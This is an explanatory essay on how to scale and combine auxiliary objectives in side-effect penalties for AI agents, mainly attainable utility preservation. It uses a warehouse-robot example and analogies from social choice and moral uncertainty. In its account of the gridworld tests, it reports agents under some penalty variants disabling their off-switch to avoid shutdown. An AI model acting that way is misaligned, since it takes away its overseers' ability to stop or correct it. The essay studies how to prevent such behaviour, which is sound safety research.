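# How to scale and combine many objectives in an AI's side-effect penalty

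## Why a penalty over many objectives needs a common scale

A side-effect penalty is a quantity that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to situations or actions. Some of the best-known penalties use a list of objectives separate from the task and penalize the agent for any change in how well it could still achieve them. The designer has to add these changes up to get a single penalty, but nobody chose their units for that purpose. Economists have long argued over the same problem in adding up different people's utilities, and moral philosophers have faced it more recently in combining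 the verdicts of rival moral theories.

### Charging an agent for its impact

A reward usually covers little more than the task. A designer who wants parcels moved writes a reward for moving parcels, and the agent gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. The designers can correct the reward at once, but doing so doesn't repair the equipment.

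With a very capable system the stakes rise. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam, and that killing a patient and destroying every cell in her body does get rid of her cancer. One can add clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list has to grow with the power of the AI. Their alternative leaves the goal simple and charges for impact of any kind:

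U = u − μR

Here u is the utility function for the task, R is the penalty term, and μ is the penalty's weight. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily, and R to have no upper limit, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact. They measure impact relative to how the world would probably have gone if the AI had never started up.

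Later writers kept this form and mostly call the penalty weight λ (lambda). *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the design into a baseline, a measure of how far the agent has departed from it, and the weight. The baseline marks zero impact. It does not set a standard for good work, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes when it contrasts this literature with research on how badly an agent can perform.

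Many objectives enter the penalty through the measure of departure. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of assorted variables (air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Io, closing numbers on the Shanghai stock exchange) and taking the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, so the units of air pressure matter little. They also suggested taking a large set of utility functions and letting R be the largest expected difference that the AI makes to any of them. Units matter a great deal in that version, because multiplying one utility function by a million will probably make it supply the largest difference every time.

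### Attainable value and the no-op

Turner and colleagues turned the second idea into something an agent can learn. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts from a set of auxiliary objectives, each with its own reward function. For each objective i the agent estimates a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a): the total reward, discounted for delay, that it could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best for objective i. This is the attainable value of that objective after that action. The designer also gives the agent a no-op, the action of doing nothing. Before any scaling, the penalty for an action is

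Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The penalty is the sum, over all auxiliary objectives, of the absolute difference between what the agent could still achieve after acting and after doing nothing.

Tracking objectives that nobody cares about is useful because side effects tend to affect many objectives at once. Breaking a vase interferes with every objective involving vases, and spilling paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor. The objective the designers should have specified is probably among those affected, so an agent that keeps a wide assortment of objectives attainable will tend to keep the right one attainable too. In Turner and colleagues' experiments in small simulated grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary objectives were enough.

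The no-op has weaknesses as a reference point. Lindner and colleagues observe that for an agent driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. But the no-op does provide a zero point, and the problem of scale would remain with any other reference point.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel, and its designer has chosen three auxiliary objectives: keeping a warehouse's ten aisles accessible, keeping charge in the battery, and keeping ten crates of glass intact. This invented example simplifies attainable values to plain counts. If the robot does nothing, it could still achieve ten open aisles, 900 watt-hours of charge and ten intact crates of glass. It can deliver the parcel by taking a long detour, by pushing an ordinary crate out of its way and into the aisles, or by taking a shortcut that clips the glass.

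| Action | Aisle access | Energy (Wh) | Intact glass crates | Raw penalty, energy in Wh | Raw penalty, energy in kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 900 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 10 | 800 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Push a crate | 4 | 890 | 10 | 16 | 6.01 |
| Shortcut past the glass | 9 | 895 | 9 | 7 | 2.005 |

For the pushed crate, the sum is |4 − 10| + |890 − 900| + |10 − 10| = 16. The detour gets by far the largest penalty of the three, even though it uses only some battery and harms nothing. If all three routes earn the same task reward, the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the glass.

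If the designer records energy in kilowatt-hours instead, the penalty is 0.1 for the detour, 2.005 for the shortcut and 6.01 for pushing the crate, so the robot takes the detour. Only the unit has changed, not the energy objective. More charge is still better than less, and the 100 watt-hours the detour uses are still a ninth of what the robot had.

Adjusting the penalty weight λ does not help, because it multiplies all the penalties alike. With energy in watt-hours, the robot stands still at a high λ and goes past the glass at a low one, and no value makes it take the detour. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with the same defect. Its controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it favours whichever reaction makes the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative is mostly oxygen. Depending on λ, the plant either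 shuts down or risks poisoning its surroundings. The penalty already measures all waste in kilograms, but it needs a unit in which equal numbers stand for equally serious effects.

The ranking of the robot's three actions depends on the unit chosen for energy. Suppose the designer measures energy in units of x watt-hours. The penalties are then 100/x for the detour, 6 + 10/x for the pushed crate and 2 + 5/x for the shortcut. The detour has the largest penalty if x is below 15, the middle one if x is between 15 and 47.5, and the smallest if x is above 47.5. Choosing x therefore means deciding how many watt-hours are worth one aisle or one crate of glass. The designer cannot work that out by studying each of the three objectives separately.

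### What a utility function leaves open

Utility theory gives a reason to think that no objective comes with a proper unit of its own. Decision theorists typically treat a utility function as a numerical record of preferences. The relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Someone facing a 60 per cent chance of rain must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the outcomes "dry and unburdened", "dry but carrying an umbrella" and "wet" have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

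The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves every decision unchanged. This is called a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit works the same way, changing the zero and the size of a degree but not the actual temperature.

A short calculation shows what these transformations do to the penalty. Replace each auxiliary reward Rᵢ by cᵢRᵢ + bᵢ, with cᵢ positive. The best way of pursuing objective i stays the same. If γ is the discount factor, the number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay, then a constant bᵢ received at every step adds up to bᵢ/(1 − γ), and the attainable value becomes

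Q′ᵢ = cᵢQᵢ + bᵢ/(1 − γ)

An objective's arbitrary zero doesn't affect the penalty, because a constant added to all its values cancels when the no-op's value is subtracted from the action's value. A multiplier cᵢ doesn't cancel, so the penalty becomes Σᵢ cᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|, and each objective's arbitrary unit acts as a weight in the sum.

Turner and colleagues know that the magnitudes are arbitrary, and they prove a result of this kind, but only for the case where all the auxiliary objectives share the same c and b. The whole penalty is then multiplied by c, and dividing by another penalty calculated from the same objectives cancels that factor. The proof does not cover rescaling only some of the objectives, as when a designer switches energy to kilowatt-hours but leaves the aisle objective unchanged.

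Equal weights do not remove the need for a common scale. Lindner and colleagues write the general penalty as a weighted sum of value differences, in which attainable utility preservation is the special case that gives each of X objectives the weight 1/X. An objective's weight and unit affect the sum only through their product, so a weight of one on kilowatt-hours is the same as a weight of one-thousandth on watt-hours. Researchers often avoid the worst of this problem by defining all the objectives on a shared interval, which is itself a choice of scale. Turner and colleagues drew every auxiliary reward at random from between 0 and 1, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, averages absolute changes over auxiliary utilities that all lie in that interval.

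### Two older debates with the same form

The same problem arises when we compare people's utilities instead of objectives. It is called interpersonal comparison and belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to get from individual preferences to a collective decision. If Alice's utilities represent only her preferences and Bob's represent only his, a 10 for Alice need not equal a 10 for Bob. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem shaped the field, regarded statements comparing different people's utilities as meaningless. Amartya Sen was more permissive and asked what follows from different assumptions about which comparisons make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes these assumptions, two of which closely fit the penalty. Under the first, we can rescale each person's welfare Wᵢ to aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ, with a different multiplier aᵢ for each person,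 without losing information, so it makes no sense to weigh Alice's gain against Bob's loss. Under the second, the added constants bᵢ can still differ, but everyone must share one multiplier, which makes gains and losses comparable. Combining objectives in a penalty requires the second assumption, but utility theory justifies only the first.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities. He argued that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information one has about the individuals. This offers some hope of objective weights for people, whose histories and nervous systems might let an observer gauge how strongly they want something. A randomly generated reward function provides no such evidence, because there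 is nothing to know about it beyond its numbers.

The other debate concerns what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is true. A popular answer is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. Its expected choice-worthiness is the average across theories, weighted by one's credence in each (the probability one assigns to its being correct). In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) illustrate the appeal with a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne all of the drug yields welfare of 50 for Anne and 0 for Charlotte, splitting it yields 49 for each, and giving Charlotte all of it yields 0 for Anne and 100 for Charlotte. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts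 fully and that it counts for nothing. The expected values of the three options are then 50, 73.5 and 50, so she should split the drug.

Here the comparison is easy because both theories value Anne's welfare identically. Without that shared value, someone could multiply all the numbers in the theory that counts chimpanzees by some k. Anne would then get the whole vial if k were below 1/48, and Charlotte would get it if k were above 24.5. MacAskill and Ord therefore defend the rule only where theories are comparable, and many pairs of theories have no shared value to compare them by. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, considers halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. Average utilitarianism condemns this and total utilitarianism requires it, but it is hard even to say how one would find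 out whether the loss under the first theory is larger than the gain under the second. The article calls this problem "formally analogous" to the one about Alice and Bob.

### Where the penalty differs

The analogy with the penalty is close but limited, because both older debates add signed values to find the best option, while a penalty adds absolute changes from a reference point. If a policy gives Alice 3 and takes 3 from Bob, on whatever scale has been chosen, the signed total is unchanged but the penalty is 6. A robot that topped up its battery on the way would be penalized for the extra charge just as it is for the charge it uses.

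Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable value as well as losses, though they admit this sounds perverse. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to the agent's being shut down, after which it could achieve none of its objectives. Disabling the off-switch then raises its attainable values, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. When they tested this in a grid world, the version that penalized only decreases disabled the switch, and the full planning version left it alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) instead averages only the negative changes, on the ground that the agent should be penalized only for harm. For the warehouse robot, the two approaches give identical figures because none of its routes raises any attainable value, so leaving out the gains would not solve the problem of differing units.

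A penalty also differs from a choice among moral theories because its overall scale matters. Multiplying every moral theory's values by ten doesn't change which option is best, but multiplying every auxiliary objective's values by ten makes the penalty ten times larger relative to the task reward, which may be enough to stop the agent from working at all. A designer therefore has to scale the objectives relative to one another and their sum relative to the task reward. Lindner and colleagues use λ for the second step, to convert the penalty's units into the reward's. Results about fair scales, such as those based on the principle of equal say, come from debates where only the first step was needed and the values were signed, so a designer who borrows them should check that they still hold for a penalty.

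A designer who knew how many watt-hours an aisle was worth could write that figure in. But a designer who knew this for every objective on a long list would hardly need the penalty, since they could put the right values straight into the reward. Auxiliary objectives were attractive because they might protect things nobody had thought to value. The designer therefore needs a normalization, a rule that sets one scale for each objective, preferably from the objective's own numbers. Turner and colleagues used a simpler method and divided the whole penalty by a single number.

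## The case for one divisor for the whole penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) puts the penalty on a usable scale with a common divisor, a single number that divides the whole sum and leaves the objectives' relative sizes as they were. Turner and colleagues define the reward that the agent learns from as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward, PENALTY is the sum of absolute changes in attainable value, and λ is the penalty weight. SCALE, the divisor, depends on the agent's current state but is the same for every auxiliary objective and every action available there. Turner and colleagues added it to make the penalty depend as little as possible on the arbitrary size of the Q-values.

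### Two candidates for the divisor

One candidate is the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Turner and colleagues allow dividing the whole penalty by the total attainable value when all the auxiliary rewards are positive, which keeps the total above zero. The scaled penalty is then the change as a fraction of everything the agent could have attained. For the warehouse robot, with energy in watt-hours, SCALE is 10 + 900 + 10 = 920. The raw penalties of 100 for the detour, 16 for the pushed crate and 7 for the shortcut become 0.109, 0.017 and 0.008.

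The other candidate is the penalty of a designated mild action. The idea comes from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier essay on the method, whose author wanted a sensible unit of impact but doubted that one could be worked out by hand. The essay proposes building a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent estimates how much using the device would change its attainable values, and measures every other impact in that unit. In case the device has unexpectedly large effects, the designer can instead use the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions as the unit. If the unit is zero, the agent must do nothing.

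For the robot, the mild action could be rolling one metre down an empty aisle. Suppose this uses 5 watt-hours and affects nothing else. The detour then has 20 times the impact of the mild action, the pushed crate 3.2 times and the shortcut 1.4 times.

### What a single divisor offers

Dividing the penalty by the no-op total lets λ keep its meaning across environments. In most of Turner and colleagues' test levels, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task). The agent can attain nothing afterwards, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero. The penalty for finishing, before division, is therefore Σᵢ |0 − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|, which equals SCALE. Dividing by SCALE gives exactly 1, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, it gains 0.33 by finishing. If λ is above 1, it never finishes, regardless of the level or the random objectives the agent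 has drawn. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too reckless.

A common divisor also leaves the designer with fewer judgements to make. The no-op total uses only numbers that the agent must learn anyway to calculate the penalty. Scaling each objective separately would require more information, such as that objective's best and worst outcomes, and a reason for using it. A common divisor also preserves deliberate differences in size between objectives. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers can use the auxiliary value functions to express how much they care about different side effects. If a designer makes each crate of glass count ten times as much, a common divisor keeps that emphasis, whereas a rule that gave every objective the same range would erase it.

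Turner and colleagues' own objectives needed little adjustment relative to one another. Each one assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, so none was likely to dwarf the rest. The level with an off-switch, for example, has only about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an essay on the experiments. If the agent could reach any of them and stay there, ignoring the time limit on episodes, a random objective's best state would give a reward of 0.95 per step on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the discounted total of a steady reward is 250 times its amount per step, so most attainable values would lie between 225 and 250. Thirty of them would add up to about 7,100. Without the divisor, the agent would stop finishing the level at a λ of about 0.00014 instead of 1.

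The essay treats these objectives as a random sample from one distribution, and the penalty as an estimate of the average change across that distribution. On this reading, there is no reason to favour any one objective, so it makes sense to add them up without scaling each one separately.

This argument no longer works when the objectives come from different sources, as they do in one use that Turner and colleagues recommend. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and reusing the attainable values it has learned as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. Nothing makes a unit of vase reward comparable to a unit of widget reward.

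### What Proposition 1 proves

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers both the auxiliary rewards and the task reward. The part on auxiliary rewards applies when every Rᵢ becomes cRᵢ + b, with the same c and b throughout. The b terms cancel, and PENALTY is multiplied by c. If SCALE is the penalty of a mild action, it is also multiplied by c, so the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE stays the same and the agent's behavior doesn't change.

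If the designer replaces the task reward R with cR + b, multiplying λ by c keeps the agent's behaviour the same, because the whole AUP reward becomes c × R_AUP + b. A goal worth 10 instead of 1 therefore needs a λ above 10 to keep the agent from finishing.

The auxiliary part can be extended slightly. Because the constants cancel within each objective, every objective could have its own bᵢ and the proof would still work, provided SCALE is a penalty. The multiplier does have to be shared. If each objective has its own cᵢ, the ratio becomes

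Σᵢ cᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σᵢ cᵢ|Qᵢ(s, mild) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

and the multipliers no longer cancel. The proposition thus assumes what social choice theorists assume when they compare gains and losses between people, namely that everyone may have a different zero but all share one unit.

In the robot example, if the designer rescales one objective by recording energy in kilowatt-hours, the no-op total falls from 920 to 20.9 and the penalty of the mild action falls from 5 to 0.005.

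| Route | Divided by no-op total, Wh | Divided by no-op total, kWh | Divided by mild action, Wh | Divided by mild action, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.109 | 0.005 | 20 | 20 |
| Push a crate | 0.017 | 0.288 | 3.2 | 1,202 |
| Shortcut past the glass | 0.008 | 0.096 | 1.4 | 401 |

With either divisor, the detour goes from the largest penalty to the smallest, as it did without one, because dividing all the penalties in a state by the same positive number cannot change their order. The mild action adds another problem. It affects only energy, so the detour's figure stays the same while those for the crate and the glass grow by a factor of almost 300 or more.

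### Moving the zero

The no-op total has another weakness, which the mild action avoids. The total sums levels of attainable value, so it depends on where each objective's zero lies. Adding a constant b to one objective's reward raises SCALE by b/(1 − γ), or 250b at a discount factor of 0.996, without changing PENALTY.

Suppose the warehouse has a backup battery holding 9,200 watt-hours, which the robot never touches, and the designer includes it in the energy objective. Every energy value rises by 9,200, whatever the robot does. The raw penalties are still 100, 16 and 7, but SCALE goes from 920 to 10,120, so the scaled penalties fall to an eleventh of their previous values. The routes keep their ranking, but a λ of 0.67 now has the effect that 0.061 had before. If the robot's run ended on delivery, for a reward of 1, the backup battery would still hold its charge. Ending the run would forfeit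 only 920 out of 10,120, so the robot would still finish its deliveries unless λ exceeded 11.

Potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning by adding hints to a reward, has a similar effect. Designers choose a potential Φ, a number for each state that reflects how promising it looks, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous one added. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that shaping preserves the optimal policies if the potential stays fixed over time, so shaping an auxiliary objective looks harmless.

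Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s) for the starting state, so the Q-value of every action in that state shifts by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses this to show that shaping doesn't change the difference between an action's value and the value of its state. For the same reason, shaping doesn't change PENALTY or the mild-action divisor. But it lowers the no-op total by Φ(s) for each objective the designer shapes. If the potential for the robot's energy objective is 460 in its present state, SCALE falls from 920 to 460 and every scaled penalty doubles. If the potential were 920, SCALE would be zero and the scaled penalty would be undefined.

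A constant added to a reward is the special case of shaping in which the potential is the same everywhere. Ordinary shaping is harder to correct for because the potential varies from state to state and the divisor varies with it, so no single change to λ will compensate. If episodes end, the potential must also be zero in terminal states, or shaping can alter the optimal policy. Even when that condition is met, shaping can produce a very different agent. Suppose it halves SCALE in the state next to the goal. The penalty for finishing is unchanged, so the penalty divided by SCALE rises from 1 to 2. With λ at 0.67, the agent used to net 0.33 for reaching the goal and now nets −0.34, so it stays where it is.

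### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each built around one kind of mistake. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. Doing the task earned a reward of 1, and making the mistake subtracted 2 points from its score, a deduction the agent never saw. The main set-up had 30 random objectives and a λ of 0.67. The agent learned the attainable values over 6,000 episodes. The full version of AUP then used them to plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld, and it passed all five tests.

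| Level | Mistake to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate into a corner | Ordinary learner |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Ordinary learner |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Ordinary learner; AUP without a model; AUP measured from the starting state; decrease-only AUP; relative reachability |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | AUP measured from a world where the agent never acted; relative reachability |
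| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP measured from the starting state |

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced relative reachability, the main alternative, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Each of its auxiliary objectives is to reach a particular state of the world. A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if the agent can never get there, and otherwise lower the more steps it takes to get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Every objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching its state, so they all have the same unit.

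That settles the units, but it also weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value access to some states much more than to others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. Their general formula for such penalties includes a "weighting or normalizing factor" for each source of value. In both relative reachability and AUP, that factor is the same for every objective.

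Relative reachability's two failures had little to do with scale. It put the vase back because the version in the test compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. In that world the vase breaks, so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty after the agent had collected its reward. It disabled the off-switch because it penalized only losses. AUP avoids the vase problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the penalty for inaction is always zero. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's reference point and absolute changes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, states outright that it would. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since both measures did well with AUP's reference point. AUP's lasting advantage is that it needs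 less computation, since relative reachability has to compare every pair of states.

The tests are good evidence that penalizing changes in attainable value can prevent side effects. The success with only five random objectives supports Turner and colleagues' explanation that the attainable values of different objectives tend to rise and fall together. But the tests are almost no evidence about how to combine objectives with different units, because all the random objectives came from the same range and none of the AUP variants used a different divisor. Krakovna and colleagues did not test this either. They tuned the penalty weight separately for each penalty in each level, choosing the best of eight values between 0.1 and 300.

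### Gains as well as losses

The off-switch level is also the main evidence for penalizing absolute changes, since decrease-only AUP disabled the switch there. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent's actions with never having acted, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if penalized only for decreases, but left it alone if penalized for any difference.

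Penalizing absolute changes was not enough, because the version of AUP without a model also disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues explain this with an objective that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch now, the objective's attainable value is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the attainable value is 249. The difference, and so the penalty, is only 1, and dividing by a SCALE of 249 makes it 0.004. The full version of AUP compares what would happen if the agent waited several steps after each choice. In one case the agent is still running and in the other it is off, so the penalty is large.

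However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone would. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job. We would want it to go ahead, but an impact penalty would discourage it. *Attainable Utility Preservation* defends penalizing absolute changes by arguing that an agent's gains in power often make life harder for others. That is a reason to penalize gains, but it doesn't establish that a gain should be penalized exactly as much as a loss of the same size, which is what the absolute value implies.

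### A single learned objective in SafeLife

A grid with a few dozen states is far simpler than a warehouse. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a larger setting called SafeLife, which has billions of possible states. SafeLife is a set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Disturbing green cells counted as a side effect but did not affect its reward.

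The researchers trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward, because random numbers for every state would have been too hard to learn from. They also dropped SCALE and used λ times the plain average of the absolute changes, which with one objective is a single absolute change. The agent spent 100,000 steps exploring at random to train the network and a million steps learning the auxiliary values. It then trained on the penalized reward while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because a λ that was too high too early would have made the agent learn to do nothing.

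On the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8 per cent of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. When new cells appeared at random, it caused 39 per cent of the side effects and earned 111 per cent of the reward. AUP did worse on the other two tasks. It caused three quarters of the side effects when clearing red cells, and 63 per cent on a harder building task, where it also earned less reward than the algorithm without a penalty. On both tasks, a simple penalty on any cell that differed from its starting state prevented more side effects than AUP but earned less reward.

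These results show that the basic idea can work well beyond toy grids, but they avoid the problem of combining objectives. With only one objective, there are no relative sizes to get wrong, and λ can set the penalty's overall size. It did so only approximately here because the learned reward had no fixed unit. Turner and colleagues note that auxiliary rewards from different runs were not comparable, so the same final λ may have meant a stronger penalty in one run than in another.

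They also tried two, four and eight objectives. Four and eight did worse than one, which surprised them because more objectives had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. They did not explain the result. A clash of scales is not an obvious cause, because the network in that comparison still produced only one number. By the paper's own recipe, the extra objectives could therefore only be rescaled copies of the first, each with separately learned values.

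According to a note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in 2021, the method works when an agent handles nearby objects, because damaging them changes what the agent can still achieve, but it may miss effects on the other side of the world. No choice of divisor can fix this, because an effect that changes no attainable value gets a penalty of zero on any scale.

### Why tuning λ is not enough

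Like SafeLife, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the sum of absolute changes but leaves out SCALE, because its method tunes λ during use. This is reasonable for setting the penalty's overall size. Within any one state, the penalty's effective weight against the task reward is λ/SCALE, and a designer can reach any such weight by changing λ alone. But neither λ nor SCALE can change how much one objective counts relative to another.

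Those relative sizes are especially important because designers usually tune λ by starting very high and lowering it. With energy in watt-hours, no λ makes the robot take the detour, so as λ falls, the robot goes from standing still to breaking the glass. If delivering the parcel earns 1 and does not end the run, the change comes at a λ of about 131, which is 920/7. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, but smaller steps would not help with this robot. When λ is lowered gradually, the action with the smallest penalty appears first, so how cautious the method is depends on how the penalty is scaled.

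Changing the relative sizes of the items in the sum requires a separate divisor for each. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes such a method for agents that learn to control one feature of their surroundings while leaving the others alone. The method penalizes changes in the other features and divides the weight λ on each feature by the largest possible difference between two of its values. A feature that runs from 0 to k gets a weight of λ/k, so its contribution always lies between 0 and λ, whatever its unit.

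## The case for giving every objective the same range

Dividing each feature's change by the largest possible difference in that feature is a form of range normalization, which scales every objective so that its best and worst options lie the same distance apart. Economists know it as the zero-one rule, because they usually set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. For a penalty, only the distance matters. If the option set is the actions open to the agent in state s, including the no-op, the range of objective i is

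Rangeᵢ(s) = maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) − minₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

and the penalty becomes

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Rangeᵢ(s)

If a designer multiplies one objective's reward by cᵢ, its change and its range are both multiplied by that factor, so the factor cancels even if the other objectives aren't rescaled. Added constants and shaping potentials also cancel.

Across the warehouse robot's four options, aisle access runs from 4 to 10, energy from 800 to 900 watt-hours, and intact glass from 9 to 10 crates. The ranges are therefore 6, 100 and 1.

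| Route | Aisle access | Energy | Glass | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Push a crate | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Shortcut past the glass | 0.167 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.217 |

This reverses the raw order in watt-hours, and switching to kilowatt-hours changes nothing, since energy's range becomes 0.1. The robot takes the detour.

The margin is small, though, because each route is the worst option for exactly one objective and so starts with a penalty of 1. Minor side effects then decide the ranking. If the detour also blocked a single aisle, its penalty would be 1.167, and the robot would push the crate and block six aisles instead. Under the rule, 100 watt-hours count as much as six blocked aisles or one crate of glass, an exchange rate the designer did not have. Defenders of the rule need to explain why anyone should accept that rate.

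### The zero-one rule for people

Most defenders of the zero-one rule have presented it as a fair way to treat people. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that it is the correct way to compare people's welfare, if welfare consists in getting what one prefers. On that view, utility is only how high the world stands in a person's own ranking. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so nothing could make Jill's position lower than Ira's. The same reasoning applies at the top. Positions in between are fractions of the distance from bottom to top, if both scales have limits. Without limits, the distance above and below every position is infinite, and Hausman thinks no comparison is possible.

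Hausman doesn't recommend comparing people this way. The rule rates people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because their scale extends further above their actual lives. One commenter on Hausman's article objects that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would count for as much as a human's. Hausman takes the rule's implausible results as a reason to reject the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. Weintraub (1996) replies that the arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that Hausman's way of testing theories of welfare could undermine other plausible theories.

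Hausman's argument suits auxiliary objectives better than it suits people. A reward function has no experiences that its values could misrepresent, so two objectives at the bottom of their scales are equally unfulfilled. But a designer needs to know how much it matters that an objective goes unfulfilled, which the argument doesn't cover. Ten smashed crates of glass and a flat battery can both score 0 on their own scales even if the designer would much rather have the flat battery.

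Hausman's scale also covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options at hand. If the robot's scales ran from zero to the no-op's values, the ranges would be 10 aisles, 900 watt-hours and 10 crates of glass. The penalties would be 0.111 for the detour, 0.206 for the shortcut and 0.611 for pushing the crate. The detour would still have the lowest penalty, now by a comfortable margin, but the other two routes would swap ranks.

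Amartya Sen doubted that the zero-one rule had any special claim to fairness. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes a 1970 passage in which he points out that one could just as symmetrically set everyone's worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1. With a fixed number of options, this is equivalent to equalizing the gap between the worst option and the average one. For the robot, this rule gives penalties of 0.351 for the detour, 0.388 for pushing the crate and 0.410 for the shortcut. The zero-one rule ranks them in the same order, but the two rules can disagree, and we can't choose between them by appealing to symmetry.

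### Lockhart's principle for moral theories

Ted Lockhart brought the rule into moral philosophy in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any situation, Lockhart gives the best available action the same degree of rightness under every theory, and does the same for the worst. If a theory ranks all the available actions equally, Lockhart counts them all as maximally right, which avoids a division by zero. A designer can avoid the same problem just as easily by leaving out of the sum any auxiliary objective that no action affects.

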